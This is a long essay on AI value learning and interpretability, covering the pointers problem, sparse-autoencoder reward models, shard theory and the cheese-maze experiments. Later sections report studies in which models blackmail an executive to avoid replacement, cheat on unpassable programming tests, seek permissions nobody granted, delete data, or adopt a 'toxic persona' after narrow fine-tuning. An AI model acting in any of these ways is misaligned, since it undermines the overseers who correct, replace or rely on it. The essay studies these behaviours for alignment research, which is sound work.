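Most teachers would choose the last pair. All four predict her behaviour perfectly, so watching her for longer would not help. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward. They also adapt an earlier result about regret, the shortfall from the best achievable outcome. Whatever an AI does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

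Preferring simpler hypotheses does not solve this problem, though it usually gets around results of this kind. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the behaviour, so a program that outputs a fitting pair needs only one short extra instruction to output the behaviour. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour. The first three pairs are close to that minimum, because once a program contains the pupil's behaviour, it takes very little code to add "reward 1 for whatever she does" or "ignore the reward". The teachers' pair also has to specify when she is tired and how that affects her.

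For real people, there are many such details. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to give the size of this bias and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish the teachers' pair from its mirror image, in which the pupil dislikes exercises (−1 at both times), chooses the action with the lowest reward when fresh and chooses the easiest action when tired. Her behaviour is the same and the description is barely longer, but an AI that pursued the mirror image's values would stop her from practising.

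Mindermann and Armstrong prove the part of the argument about the three simple pairs, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the intended pair is more complex, and support this with evidence about human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The mirror image is a serious problem even if the conjecture is false.

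People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI would have to get these from somewhere other than a preference for simplicity.

A network trained on human writing may have learned how people judge what others want and what gets in their way. Novels, advice columns and school reports are full of remarks like "she was too tired to concentrate", and a network that predicts such text well probably models the judgements behind it. Developers who relied on its concept of what a pupil wants would still be making the normative assumption that ordinary human judgements of this kind are roughly right. But that is more credible than assuming that the simplest explanation of behaviour is right, and they would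 not have to write down every bias by hand.

### What access to internals adds

An observer with black-box access to a system can run it in any situation and record its output. With white-box access, the observer can also see the algorithm's components and connections, but they have no meaningful names. With structured white-box access, the components are also labeled by function, with labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences". Mindermann and Armstrong's result concerns black-box access. Researchers have white-box access to a trained network and hope that features will supply the labels.

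White-box access rules out many explanations. If the pupil were a program, researchers could check whether it contains a step that compares options, which a planner that ignores rewards would not need. But labelling the program's components raises a similar problem. If two components both receive observations and feed into the choice of action, an observer could call one "beliefs" and the other "preferences", or the reverse, and both labellings would fit the wiring. An observer could also call almost the whole program the "action selector" and use "preferences" only for a channel that passes information along. This labelling recreates the planner that ignores rewards, and it is simpler than the sensible one because it needs no precise boundaries between the components.

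Observers can narrow down which parts of a system to call beliefs, preferences or biases by requiring more of each label. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in them often accompanies a personal crisis. A few such requirements might be enough to sort the whole system, but beliefs, preferences and biases might also be so entangled that even many examples could not separate them. There may even be no component that deserves the label "preferences", because preferences may be something that onlookers calculate from a system's parameters but the system itself never calculates. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* made the basic point that anyone who looks inside a brain still has to know how to interpret the data, and Shah agreed.

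The relevant internals for value learning would be the pupil's, but nobody has white-box access to her. Developers do have white-box access to the tutor, which contains a model of her. That could be an advantage, since the tutor may already represent her beliefs, her wants and the mistakes she tends to make separately, if doing so helps to predict her. Developers could check this by changing only her beliefs. If she wrongly thinks that tomorrow's test is cancelled, a feature for what she wants should stay the same while the tutor's prediction of her behaviour changes. If the feature changes too, it is probably tracking her behaviour.

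### The pointers problem

Knowing that a parent wants her daughter to understand fractions does not tell an AI what in the world this wish refers to. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that this is a general difficulty, and he shows it in an idealised agent with no biases at all. The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

where *X* stands for the variables in the agent's model of the world and do(*a*) means that the agent takes action *a*. Most of these variables are not sensor readings. People perceive light and sound and infer trees, cars and other people's happiness from them. The utility function *u* takes the inferred things as inputs. A person also wants other people really to be happy, whatever she herself believes about it.

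An AI that learns from a person's reactions can easily end up serving her estimate of whether she has what she wants, rather than what she wants. Suppose a parent wants her daughter to understand fractions but sees only a school report. After a good report she thinks it 90% likely that her daughter understands them, and after a bad one 10%. If a tutor teaches well, the girl has a 60% chance of understanding and a 62.5% chance of a good report, so the parent's average estimate is also 60%. If the tutor coaches the girl for the report, a good report is certain but her chance of understanding is only 50%. The parent's estimate rises to 90%, so an AI that maximised that estimate would choose coaching.

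In Wentworth's own example, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low when she notices mass graves in a news picture, but not when the pictures leave out the killings. The AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. Asking her to rank the AI's actions directly does not solve this, because she cannot foresee all their effects. Her model of the world may not even include some of those actions, just as a premodern thinker's would not have included genetic engineering.

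Even a perfectly rational person can have values that her choices cannot reveal. For example, she may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of her choices will ever affect. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls the task of predicting such values from a limited sample the value generalization problem.

The hardest cases arise when a person values something that does not exist. If she wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that adopts her model of the world will predict badly, while an AI that uses its own model will find nothing that her wish applies to. One commenter on Wentworth's post observes that people have often discovered that something they valued was not real. The commenter would have the AI learn how people would want such cases handled, instead of applying a translation rule that researchers devised.

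### Features as pointers

A feature could provide part of a solution to the pointers problem. The tutor infers from text whether a pupil understands fractions, so a feature for understanding is already an inferred variable. Developers who found that feature could refer to it directly, without defining understanding in terms of quiz answers or reports.

They would still have to check that the tutor's variable matches the human one, and natural abstractions make a match more plausible for understanding than for values as a whole. They would also have to avoid repeating the mistake with the school report, because the strength of the feature is only the tutor's own estimate that the pupil understands. A tutor that maximised it could steer towards conversations in which the pupil only appears to understand. A better design would have the tutor predict the results of each possible reply and use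 the feature to judge them. The feature would then have to work on imagined situations as well as observed ones, and the design would depend on the accuracy of the tutor's predictions.

In Wentworth's most hopeful scenario, which he calls "alignment by default", human values would be fairly easy to find in a network. These values help to explain much of what people do, so a network trained to predict people may form a concept of human values without being taught it. Developers then train the network further on a modest number of examples of good and bad outcomes, some of them mislabelled. Because the network already has a concept that nearly fits the examples, this training may lead it to use that concept instead of building a new one that reproduces the labelling errors.

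However, the network may also have a good concept of what the people who labelled the examples would approve. That concept fits the examples better than human values do because it also accounts for the labellers' errors, and training rewards a better fit. The scenario therefore seems to need either labels with few systematic errors or a network that represents human values much more simply than it represents what the labellers would approve.

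By 2022 Wentworth had become less committed to values as the first target. *The Plan* (2022), an update on his research, keeps ambitious value learning as the main long-term target. For the medium term, it proposes finding out empirically which targets are natural to express in a system's internal concepts. The candidates include human values, corrigibility (accepting correction), imitation of people and "Do What I Mean". *The Plan* (2023) proposes that researchers first make interpretability reliable and then look through an AI's concepts for a good target.

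What a user means has clear advantages as a target. A tutor has to model it to hold any useful conversation, it concerns one person at a time, and the user can correct a wrong guess within seconds, which nobody can do for a guess about human values. These are reasons to expect a cleaner feature, although only experiments could show that one exists. The drawback is that a pupil may well mean "give me the answers so that I can stop", and a system aimed at the user's meaning would leave it to people to decide when that is good for her.

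### Four things a "values" feature could be

Suppose an SAE trained on the tutor has a latent that fires on passages about what matters to people. It might be labeled "human values", but at least four things could explain why it fires.

| What the latent tracks | Example in the tutor | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Words for values | Fires on "honesty" in a spelling list | Describe an honest act without moral vocabulary |
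| What people say they value | Fires on "independence", which parents praise at open evenings | Find cases where parents say one thing and choose another |
| What raters reward | Fires on cheerful, polished replies | Use pairs in which raters preferred a flattering reply with a mistake in it |
| What people would endorse on reflection | Fires on help that a parent still favours after hearing the objections | Compare judgements before and after long deliberation |

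The first three are fairly easy to tell apart, because developers can collect cases in which they diverge. Translations and paraphrases help identify the first. If the latent responds to an honest act in a story that never mentions honesty, it tracks more than the word. Causal tests also help, since a latent for the word should mainly affect which words the tutor writes.

Reflection is much harder to test. People seldom deliberate at length about a single question and record the result, so there are few examples to label. Their conclusions also depend on how they deliberate. Mindermann and Armstrong cite experiments in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument, and others in which the order of questions affected how people assessed their own values. A latent that matched the result of one deliberation might not match that of another that began with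 a different argument.

A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggests handling this problem in two stages. The AI would first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, then learn those values only from lives that go that way. Shah points out that this treats everything people do as a possible mistake except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He considers this assumption better than most, but not safe. For example, people may say they want freedom from manipulation but be better off if an AI argued with them about what they care about. The commenter agrees that he is almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his own life to go.

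A language model's training text would contain a lot about the first two senses. It contains less about reflection, though regrets, diaries and moral philosophy must supply some. If a network has a clear "values" feature, it therefore most likely represents what people say they value, and developers should want strong evidence before treating it as anything more.

### Reading a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's replies during training, and its features offer the most direct view of what raters reward. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model called SARM, whose scores come entirely from SAE latents.

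A reward model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which a rater preferred. It gives each reply a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

fits the raters' choices. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 88%. An ordinary reward model calculates the score from activations that nobody can read. Zhang and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million text sequences and only the activation at the last token of each. They hoped that these activations would summarise a passage and so yield abstract latents. They then discarded the layers above and calculated the score as a weighted sum of the codes:

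*r* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃ + …

Training on 80,000 preference pairs set the weights *w* and adjusted the layers below the SAE, but left the SAE's encoder fixed. GPT-4o described each latent based on the passages that activated it.

Some of the weights look sensible. Latents for harmful actions and advice (−0.00088) and for derogatory language (−0.00083) had negative weights, while one for ethical considerations had a positive weight (+0.00071). But a latent for calculations and programming had a higher weight (+0.00080) than the one for ethics, though few people would say they value programming more. The weights cannot serve as a ranking of values, because they reflect which replies won in this dataset and because a latent's contribution also depends on how strongly it fires.

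The descriptions also fit the latents rather loosely. The passages that activated the "ethical considerations" latent include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a polite offer to answer further questions. The "derogatory" latent activated on a mild joke about three men in a bar. These latents may track the tone of a reply as much as its ethics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE training does not guarantee that features match the concepts people want.

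To test whether latents could be used to control the reward model, they found the one whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected replies in a set of safety examples, then multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores on safety examples rose clearly, while scores on unrelated examples hardly changed. The lack of change on unrelated examples follows largely from the design, because changing a latent's weight cannot affect the score of a reply on which the latent is inactive. It does show that this latent was seldom important outside the safety examples. They changed only the reward model's scores and did not train a language model on the new ones.

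Interpretability did not lower the scores. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better reply, the largest SARM scored 73.6. The best other model that Zhang and colleagues list scored 72.5 with about six times as many parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. Two smaller SARMs scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained SAE encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the largest model's score to 68.4, so the SAE's features contributed to its performance. Training the SAE on every token instead of the last one gave 71.5, which modestly supports the idea that summaries make better features for this purpose.

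The explanations are less compact than the formula suggests, since up to 192 of 65,536 latents can contribute to each score in the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A developer can see exactly how the score adds up and still struggle to say in a sentence why one reply scored higher than another. SARM still helps developers find faults. If the tutor's reward model had a large positive weight on "tells the pupil she is clever", its developers could notice this before training the tutor.

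The preferences raters express can also depend on how researchers ask for them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has to assume some model of how people form preferences, and if that model describes people badly, training may learn a poor approximation of what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) examines whether researchers can influence people to express preferences in the way the assumed model describes. This approach treats the preferences people express as separate from the reward function behind them, and a reward model's features are evidence about the expressed preferences.

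### Disagreement between people

SARM's scoring formula does not represent disagreement among raters. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a tutor that gives hints and 40% always prefer one that makes pupils struggle. The best-fitting score difference is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. It would be the same if every rater were nearly undecided and chose hints 60% of the time. A tutor that gives hints would suit the undecided raters fairly well, but it would go against the firm wishes of 40% of the divided group. The scores do not distinguish these cases, so neither do the weights on latents.

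A language model's own features might do better. To predict what a strict teacher and an anxious parent will each write, a network needs some representation of how they differ. Developers could look for features that track each group's judgements and see where the groups agree before deciding on the tutor's aim. But the groups also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If one group blamed a pupil's skipped homework on her character and another blamed her circumstances, they would infer different values from it. Any division of her behaviour into values and mistakes therefore partly reflects who made it. A complete set of features could reveal the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide how much each group's judgement counts.

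### Concepts that change as a system learns

A target that is clear today may become ambiguous as the system learns more. Suppose pupils with high marks in the tutor's early data nearly always understood the subject. The tutor may then have a single concept, "doing well", which its developers choose as its aim. With more experience, it learns to separate marks from understanding. The aim could now mean either one, and the examples the developers used to select "doing well" fit both.

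Freezing the old concept would avoid a sudden change of aim, but the tutor would then judge its increasingly accurate predictions by a crude standard. Letting the concept develop keeps it accurate but requires the developers to check how it changes. They could keep training on examples of the intended target while the tutor learns, so that the concept develops along with the rest of the tutor's model. But this requires a good specification of the target, and the developers looked for a feature partly because they lacked one.

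Narrow value learning handles such changes better, because Christiano expects the AI to keep gathering data and asking its users questions as their interactions with it change. When marks no longer reflect understanding, the tutor can ask a teacher which matters. This works as long as the teacher can understand the distinction, but a tutor that learns faster than its users will eventually make distinctions they can't understand.

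## Finding what drives the system's own behaviour

An AI tutor could represent everything a parent and a teacher disagree about and still choose its replies by how much they please the pupil. Finding the concepts a system represents is therefore a different task from finding its motives. A motive here is whatever makes a system more likely to take one action than another.

A feature can affect behaviour without being a motive. Suppose developers artificially raise the tutor's "understands fractions" feature and the tutor moves on to the next topic. A tutor that aims to help pupils understand would do that, but so would one that aims to please them, because pupils get bored with exercises they can already do. The developers would learn more from a case like the proud pupil's wrong proof.

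A feature that is active during bad behaviour may even restrain it. When Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview tried to gain permissions that nobody had given it, features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise that it should stop.

### Shard theory

Pope and Turner (2022) define a shard of value as the contextually activated computations that result from similar past reinforcement events. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes shard theory as focused on the similarities between AI training and how a person learns within a lifetime.

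A shard can become more sophisticated over time. After a small child enjoys juice from a pouch, the resulting shard may at first only make her reach for a pouch in front of her. As she learns how the world works, the shard can come to favour plans that lead to juice later, such as walking to the kitchen. Several shards may be active at once. Pope and Turner describe their competition as bidding, in which each shard raises the chance of plans that lead to what it favours.

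The theory doesn't prescribe a formula, but a simple one makes the idea concrete. In context *c*, let the score of a plan *a* be

score(*a*) = *g*₁(*c*)*v*₁(*a*) + *g*₂(*c*)*v*₂(*a*) + …

where *g*ᵢ(*c*) is how active shard *i* is in that context and *v*ᵢ(*a*) is how strongly it favours the plan. Suppose a pupil shows the tutor a wrong proof. One shard favours explaining the mistake, with *v* = 1 for that reply and 0 for praise, and another favours praise in the same way. If the pupil has just asked why the proof fails, the activities might be 0.8 and 0.3, so the tutor explains. If she seems discouraged, they might be 0.4 and 0.7, so it praises her. Rewarding the praise would make the second shard more active with discouraged pupils in future.

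A tutor whose only aim is to help pupils understand might make the same two choices, since praise can keep a discouraged pupil working. Researchers therefore can't distinguish between the theories by observing behaviour in a few cases. Shard theory predicts that the network contains several influences on action, each active in contexts like those where it earned reward. If shard theory is right, researchers should also be able to weaken one influence without weakening the others.

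Some animals appear to choose between behaviours in roughly this way. In the lamprey, separate brain regions handle behaviours such as tracking prey and fleeing predators, and each region sends a signal to the striatum. The striatum and surrounding circuits inhibit every behaviour until one signal wins. This shows that competition can select actions without a master goal, though it is only an analogy for trained networks. Some critics see such parallels as evidence that the sound parts of shard theory were already in neuroscience.

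Pope and Turner also argue that the genome can't wire fear directly to the concept of death, because it can't specify where in a brain that concept will form. A researcher can't easily find a network's concept of a tree for much the same reason. Pope and Turner infer that learning from simpler rewards must connect the fear to the concept. One objection is that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replies to objections of this kind that genes can influence how a brain learns without encoding what it learns. If the argument is right, developers might be able to give a system an aim by choosing its rewards well, without first locating the relevant concept. They would still need a way to check which aim they had produced.

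### The cheese and the corner

The best-known experiment on these predictions used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network's input was a small colour picture of the maze, and at each step it could move in one of four directions or stay put. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for the top right earned much the same reward, as pleasing and teaching did for the tutor.

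Turner supervised a project in which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). The network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the corner instead. They examined 5,239 runs in which the paths to the two places diverged at some square. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4% of the time.

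The network's choice therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese also helped to predict the choice, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. This is odd for a system that plans the shortest route, since walls make the straight-line distance irrelevant. The result suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggered the network to pursue it, as shard theory would predict.

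The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By eye, they found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. To test the role of these channels, they replaced their values with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels thus influenced the network mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carried other information.

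Changing a single number was often enough to redirect the network. When the researchers set one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to +5.5, the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the top-right corner. They measured its success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right moves along the direct path:

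(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the probability of a correct move averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even at 0.695 per move, a network would complete a ten-move path without a mistake less than 3% of the time, although it could make a mistake and still arrive. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more reliably, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had missed.

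Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the network there, while subtracting it did nothing. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the two changes might interfere.

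This is fairly good evidence that researchers could separately adjust two influences on the network's behaviour, but weaker evidence that they had found the motives themselves. The 11 channels represent where the cheese is, and subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Both edits may therefore have changed the network's information about the cheese without changing whatever made it seek cheese. Similarly, convincing the tutor that a confused pupil had understood would change its next reply but not its aim.

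A single goal could also explain part of the behaviour. A system that valued both the cheese and the corner, but valued each less the further away it was, would choose differently in different mazes. The result about straight-line distance is only weak evidence against this explanation, because a network might use straight-line distance as an easily computed estimate of the number of steps. The network also had only 3.5 million parameters and learned everything from reward in one kind of environment.

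### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Language models learn to predict a vast amount of text before developers reward them for anything, so the influences on their behaviour may have a different origin. Emergent misalignment gives some evidence about this. Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

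*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when it was asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers tested models on 44 prompts and used another model to count answers that showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

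Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues rewarded it for inaccurate answers, and it became more broadly misaligned as training went on. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a full bad answer to imitate, so they suggest that training drew on a pattern the model already contained. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

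To find the pattern, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its original training. They ran the model on the 44 prompts before and after the bad fine-tuning and picked 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen. They then steered the original model with each one by adding the latent's direction to the activations while the model ran. Ten latents stood out for producing misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

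The most effective latent responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm.

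Their explanation is that a model learns to write many kinds of character because its training text contains them. When developers train it on bad advice, strengthening a character who gives such advice is an easy way to lower the training loss, and the character's other habits come with it. The effects of individual latents complicate this explanation. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents did produce errors. No single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's mixture of bad behaviours, so several influences probably contributed.

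The toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score first rose above zero when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, although some kinds of misbehaviour on a broader test did not fully return to their original levels.

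This was an easy case for an SAE. The researchers already knew about the bad behaviour and had prompts that brought it out. They had also compared models before and after short, narrow training, so the relevant latents were likely among those that changed most.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models with publicly available weights. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that caused misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

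These findings support shard theory's idea of several influences that become more or less active, but they fit less well with its claim that values come from reinforcement. The content of the toxic persona seems to come from stories that the model learned to predict. Defenders could count every training update as a kind of reinforcement, but then almost everything in a network would be a shard. The breadth of the change also fits the theory poorly. If training strengthens influences in contexts like the rewarded ones, training on bad advice about cars should mostly lead to more bad advice about cars.

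The findings also show that the same feature can represent a villain in a story and make the model's own replies villainous. Developers therefore couldn't sort the tutor's features into concepts and motives. They would have to check when each feature is active and what it does then.

### Desperation and calm

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a similar overlap. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They ran the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When the researchers increased the dose of Tylenol a user said he had taken, and changed nothing else in the message, the "afraid" vector became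 more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The vectors also affect what the model chooses. The researchers offered it pairs of activities from a list of 64, some appealing and some repugnant. It usually picked the activity that more strongly activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of these vectors while the model read an option made it more likely to pick that option. Anthropic stresses that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

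In one experiment, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The released model rarely behaves this way.

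Desperation seems to change what the model will do in pursuit of an aim, but it isn't an aim itself. In the formula for shards, this would be a change in how active the various shards are. The effects are hard to predict from the names of the emotions. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. In Claude Mythos Preview, positive emotions tended to make harmful actions, such as deleting important data, more likely, so developers can't assume that making a model cheerful will make it safe.

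An active emotion vector may also represent someone else's emotion. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet, and again when the model reasoned about its own situation and decided on blackmail. Someone monitoring the tutor for desperation would need to determine whether the vector represented the tutor's desperation or a pupil's.

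The researchers repeated the steering in programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating, and steering toward "calm" reduced it. In some cases the model's written reasoning still seemed composed and methodical despite the added desperation, so a person who read only the text would have missed the influence.

Like the toxic persona, these vectors come largely from the text a model learns to predict. Later training changes when they are active. In Sonnet 4.5, this training made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" vector less active.

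### Whether the motives are in the network

A more radical objection is that the shards aren't in the network at all. "Shard" here means any of the pieces into which events in the world divide and develop, which is broader than Pope and Turner's usage. The conflict between farmers and bandits, which makes a protector useful, explains far more about a king than his molecules do. A network's training data contains only scattered traces of such processes, and on this view those traces don't come together in one place among its activations or weights. Researchers would then do better to study the data, the ways companies train their models, and the tools and institutions around them.

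Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked how this fits with the abstract features that Templeton and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, since the argument seems to imply that SAEs shouldn't find any. The objector answered that SAEs find abstract features of words and text, which differ from features of reality. A language model may therefore have a feature for talk about kings but no representation of what a king does to a kingdom.

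Another participant replied that these models are trained to predict text, and mentioned a gender feature whose removal changed a model's pronoun predictions. The objector asked whether removing it would also stop the model from discussing anisogamy, the difference in size between male and female sex cells. Nobody in the exchange had tested this on a large model. The experiment would be useful because a feature used for both grammar and biology would be hard to dismiss as a pattern in words.

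The strong form of the objection doesn't fit the steering results. Adding a single direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and steering with another changed how often Claude resorted to blackmail. One reason to expect some concentration is that when many of a network's conclusions depend on recognising the same situation, sharing one feature is more efficient than using a separate partial copy for each. Researchers can also study influences spread over many neurons, as they do when they use SAEs to study features in superposition.

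A weaker form of the claim is more convincing. A language model writes one token at a time and reads its own output before writing the next, so part of what keeps it on a course of action is in the text. Claude's emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to what it is about to write and don't store a mood over time. In the programming tasks, the "desperate" vector's activation rose after each failed attempt and fell once a cheating solution passed the tests. The record of failure that the model kept reading was outside its parameters, and without that record the activation would presumably have subsided.

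The same could happen to an AI tutor that keeps notes on its pupils. If it notes that they liked its jokes but not its explanations, it may tell more jokes next time and then record more jokes that they liked. It could drift towards entertaining pupils even if its features showed only a slight preference for doing so at any one step. Developers would have to study the tutor together with its notes and pupils to find that motive.

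### Looking for shards in what training changed

Researchers can also look for shards in the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network. In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Drori gives each part of Pope and Turner's definition a measurable meaning. "Contextually activated computations" become directions in parameter space, which has one dimension for each of the network's parameters. "Similar reinforcement events" become parameter updates in the same cluster.

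An update can belong to several clusters, so Drori suggests grouping them with an SAE. If Δθ is the change in all the parameters at one training step, the SAE would describe it as

Δθ ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + *z*₃**d**₃ + …

with most of the codes *z* equal to zero. Each direction **d** would count as a shard, and the updates in which its code is active would be its history. In the tutor, one direction might appear mainly after rewards for patient explanation and another after rewards for praising discouraged pupils.

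The main difficulty is size. An SAE with 10,000 latents for the maze network would need 35 billion numbers for its directions alone, and one update to a language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Drori suggests studying only some of the parameters, training the SAE during reinforcement learning so that only recent updates need storing, and using a compressed SAE. It may also be impossible to describe an update with only about a hundred latents. There is some reason for optimism, since Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes language models very sparsely, and many researchers suspect that it mostly strengthens or weakens existing circuits.

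If that suspicion is right, the method would find updates that strengthened something but not where that thing came from. For example, it might find an update that makes the toxic persona more active, but the persona's content would come from earlier training. An SAE also returns directions for whatever data it is given, so finding some would not confirm shard theory. Researchers would have to show that a direction does what its history suggests. For instance, they could subtract the "praise" direction from the tutor's parameters and check whether the tutor praises discouraged pupils less but still explains as well as before.

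### What would count against shard theory

Shard theory is easy to fit to almost any result, because nearly every neural network responds differently in different contexts. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, has a network that evaluates board positions, and its evaluations surely depend on context. Calling parts of that network shards would add nothing unless it led to a prediction that doesn't follow from the ordinary description.

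Finding a single mechanism that makes the same trade-offs everywhere would count against the theory. Developers could estimate how much pleasure the tutor gives up for a given gain in understanding, with confident and discouraged pupils, in algebra and in essay writing. If the rate were always the same, and one edit inside the network shifted it equally in every case, a single aim would be the better explanation. A general search process that works towards one represented goal would produce this pattern.

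Developers could also test the role of training history by training two copies of the tutor, one rewarded for praise only when the pupil is discouraged and the other only when the pupil is proud, with about the same total reward. Shard theory predicts that each copy will mainly praise the kind of pupil it was rewarded for praising. If both praised everyone equally, the context of the reward would not have mattered much. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes behaviour broadly, already looks a little like that. A defender of shard theory can say that the reward strengthened a persona that was general from the start, but this defence would be much stronger if the theory could predict which computation training will strengthen.

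A system that can reflect on its own aims might reconcile competing shards into a single consistent aim, and the result could depend on which shards were active when it began to reflect. Finding one aim in a finished system would then not refute the theory's account of how that aim arose. To test that account, developers would have to look for separate shards early in training and follow them to see whether they merge.

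## Changing a system's aims through its features

Suppose the developers of the AI tutor have found its concept of understanding, and have good evidence that it picks its replies by how much they please the pupil. They want it to pick replies by how much they help the pupil understand instead, without making it worse at mathematics. The most direct proposal is to find the part of the tutor that plans its replies and give that part a different goal. In practice, researchers have mostly taken the simpler approach of pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction and seeing how its behaviour changes.

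### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes that researchers find the system's internal concept of the alignment target and the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, then rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for ways to reach the target. He calls this retargeting the search. He had noticed that people who proposed complicated training schemes often added that good interpretability tools would make the scheme work much better. He thought that developers with tools that good could skip the scheme.

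The recipe assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the system has a concept of the target. Wentworth also assumes that training produces a search process general enough to accept different goals, much as a route planner accepts different destinations. This second assumption comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which examines when a trained model will itself be an optimiser and how its objective may differ from the loss that developers trained it on.

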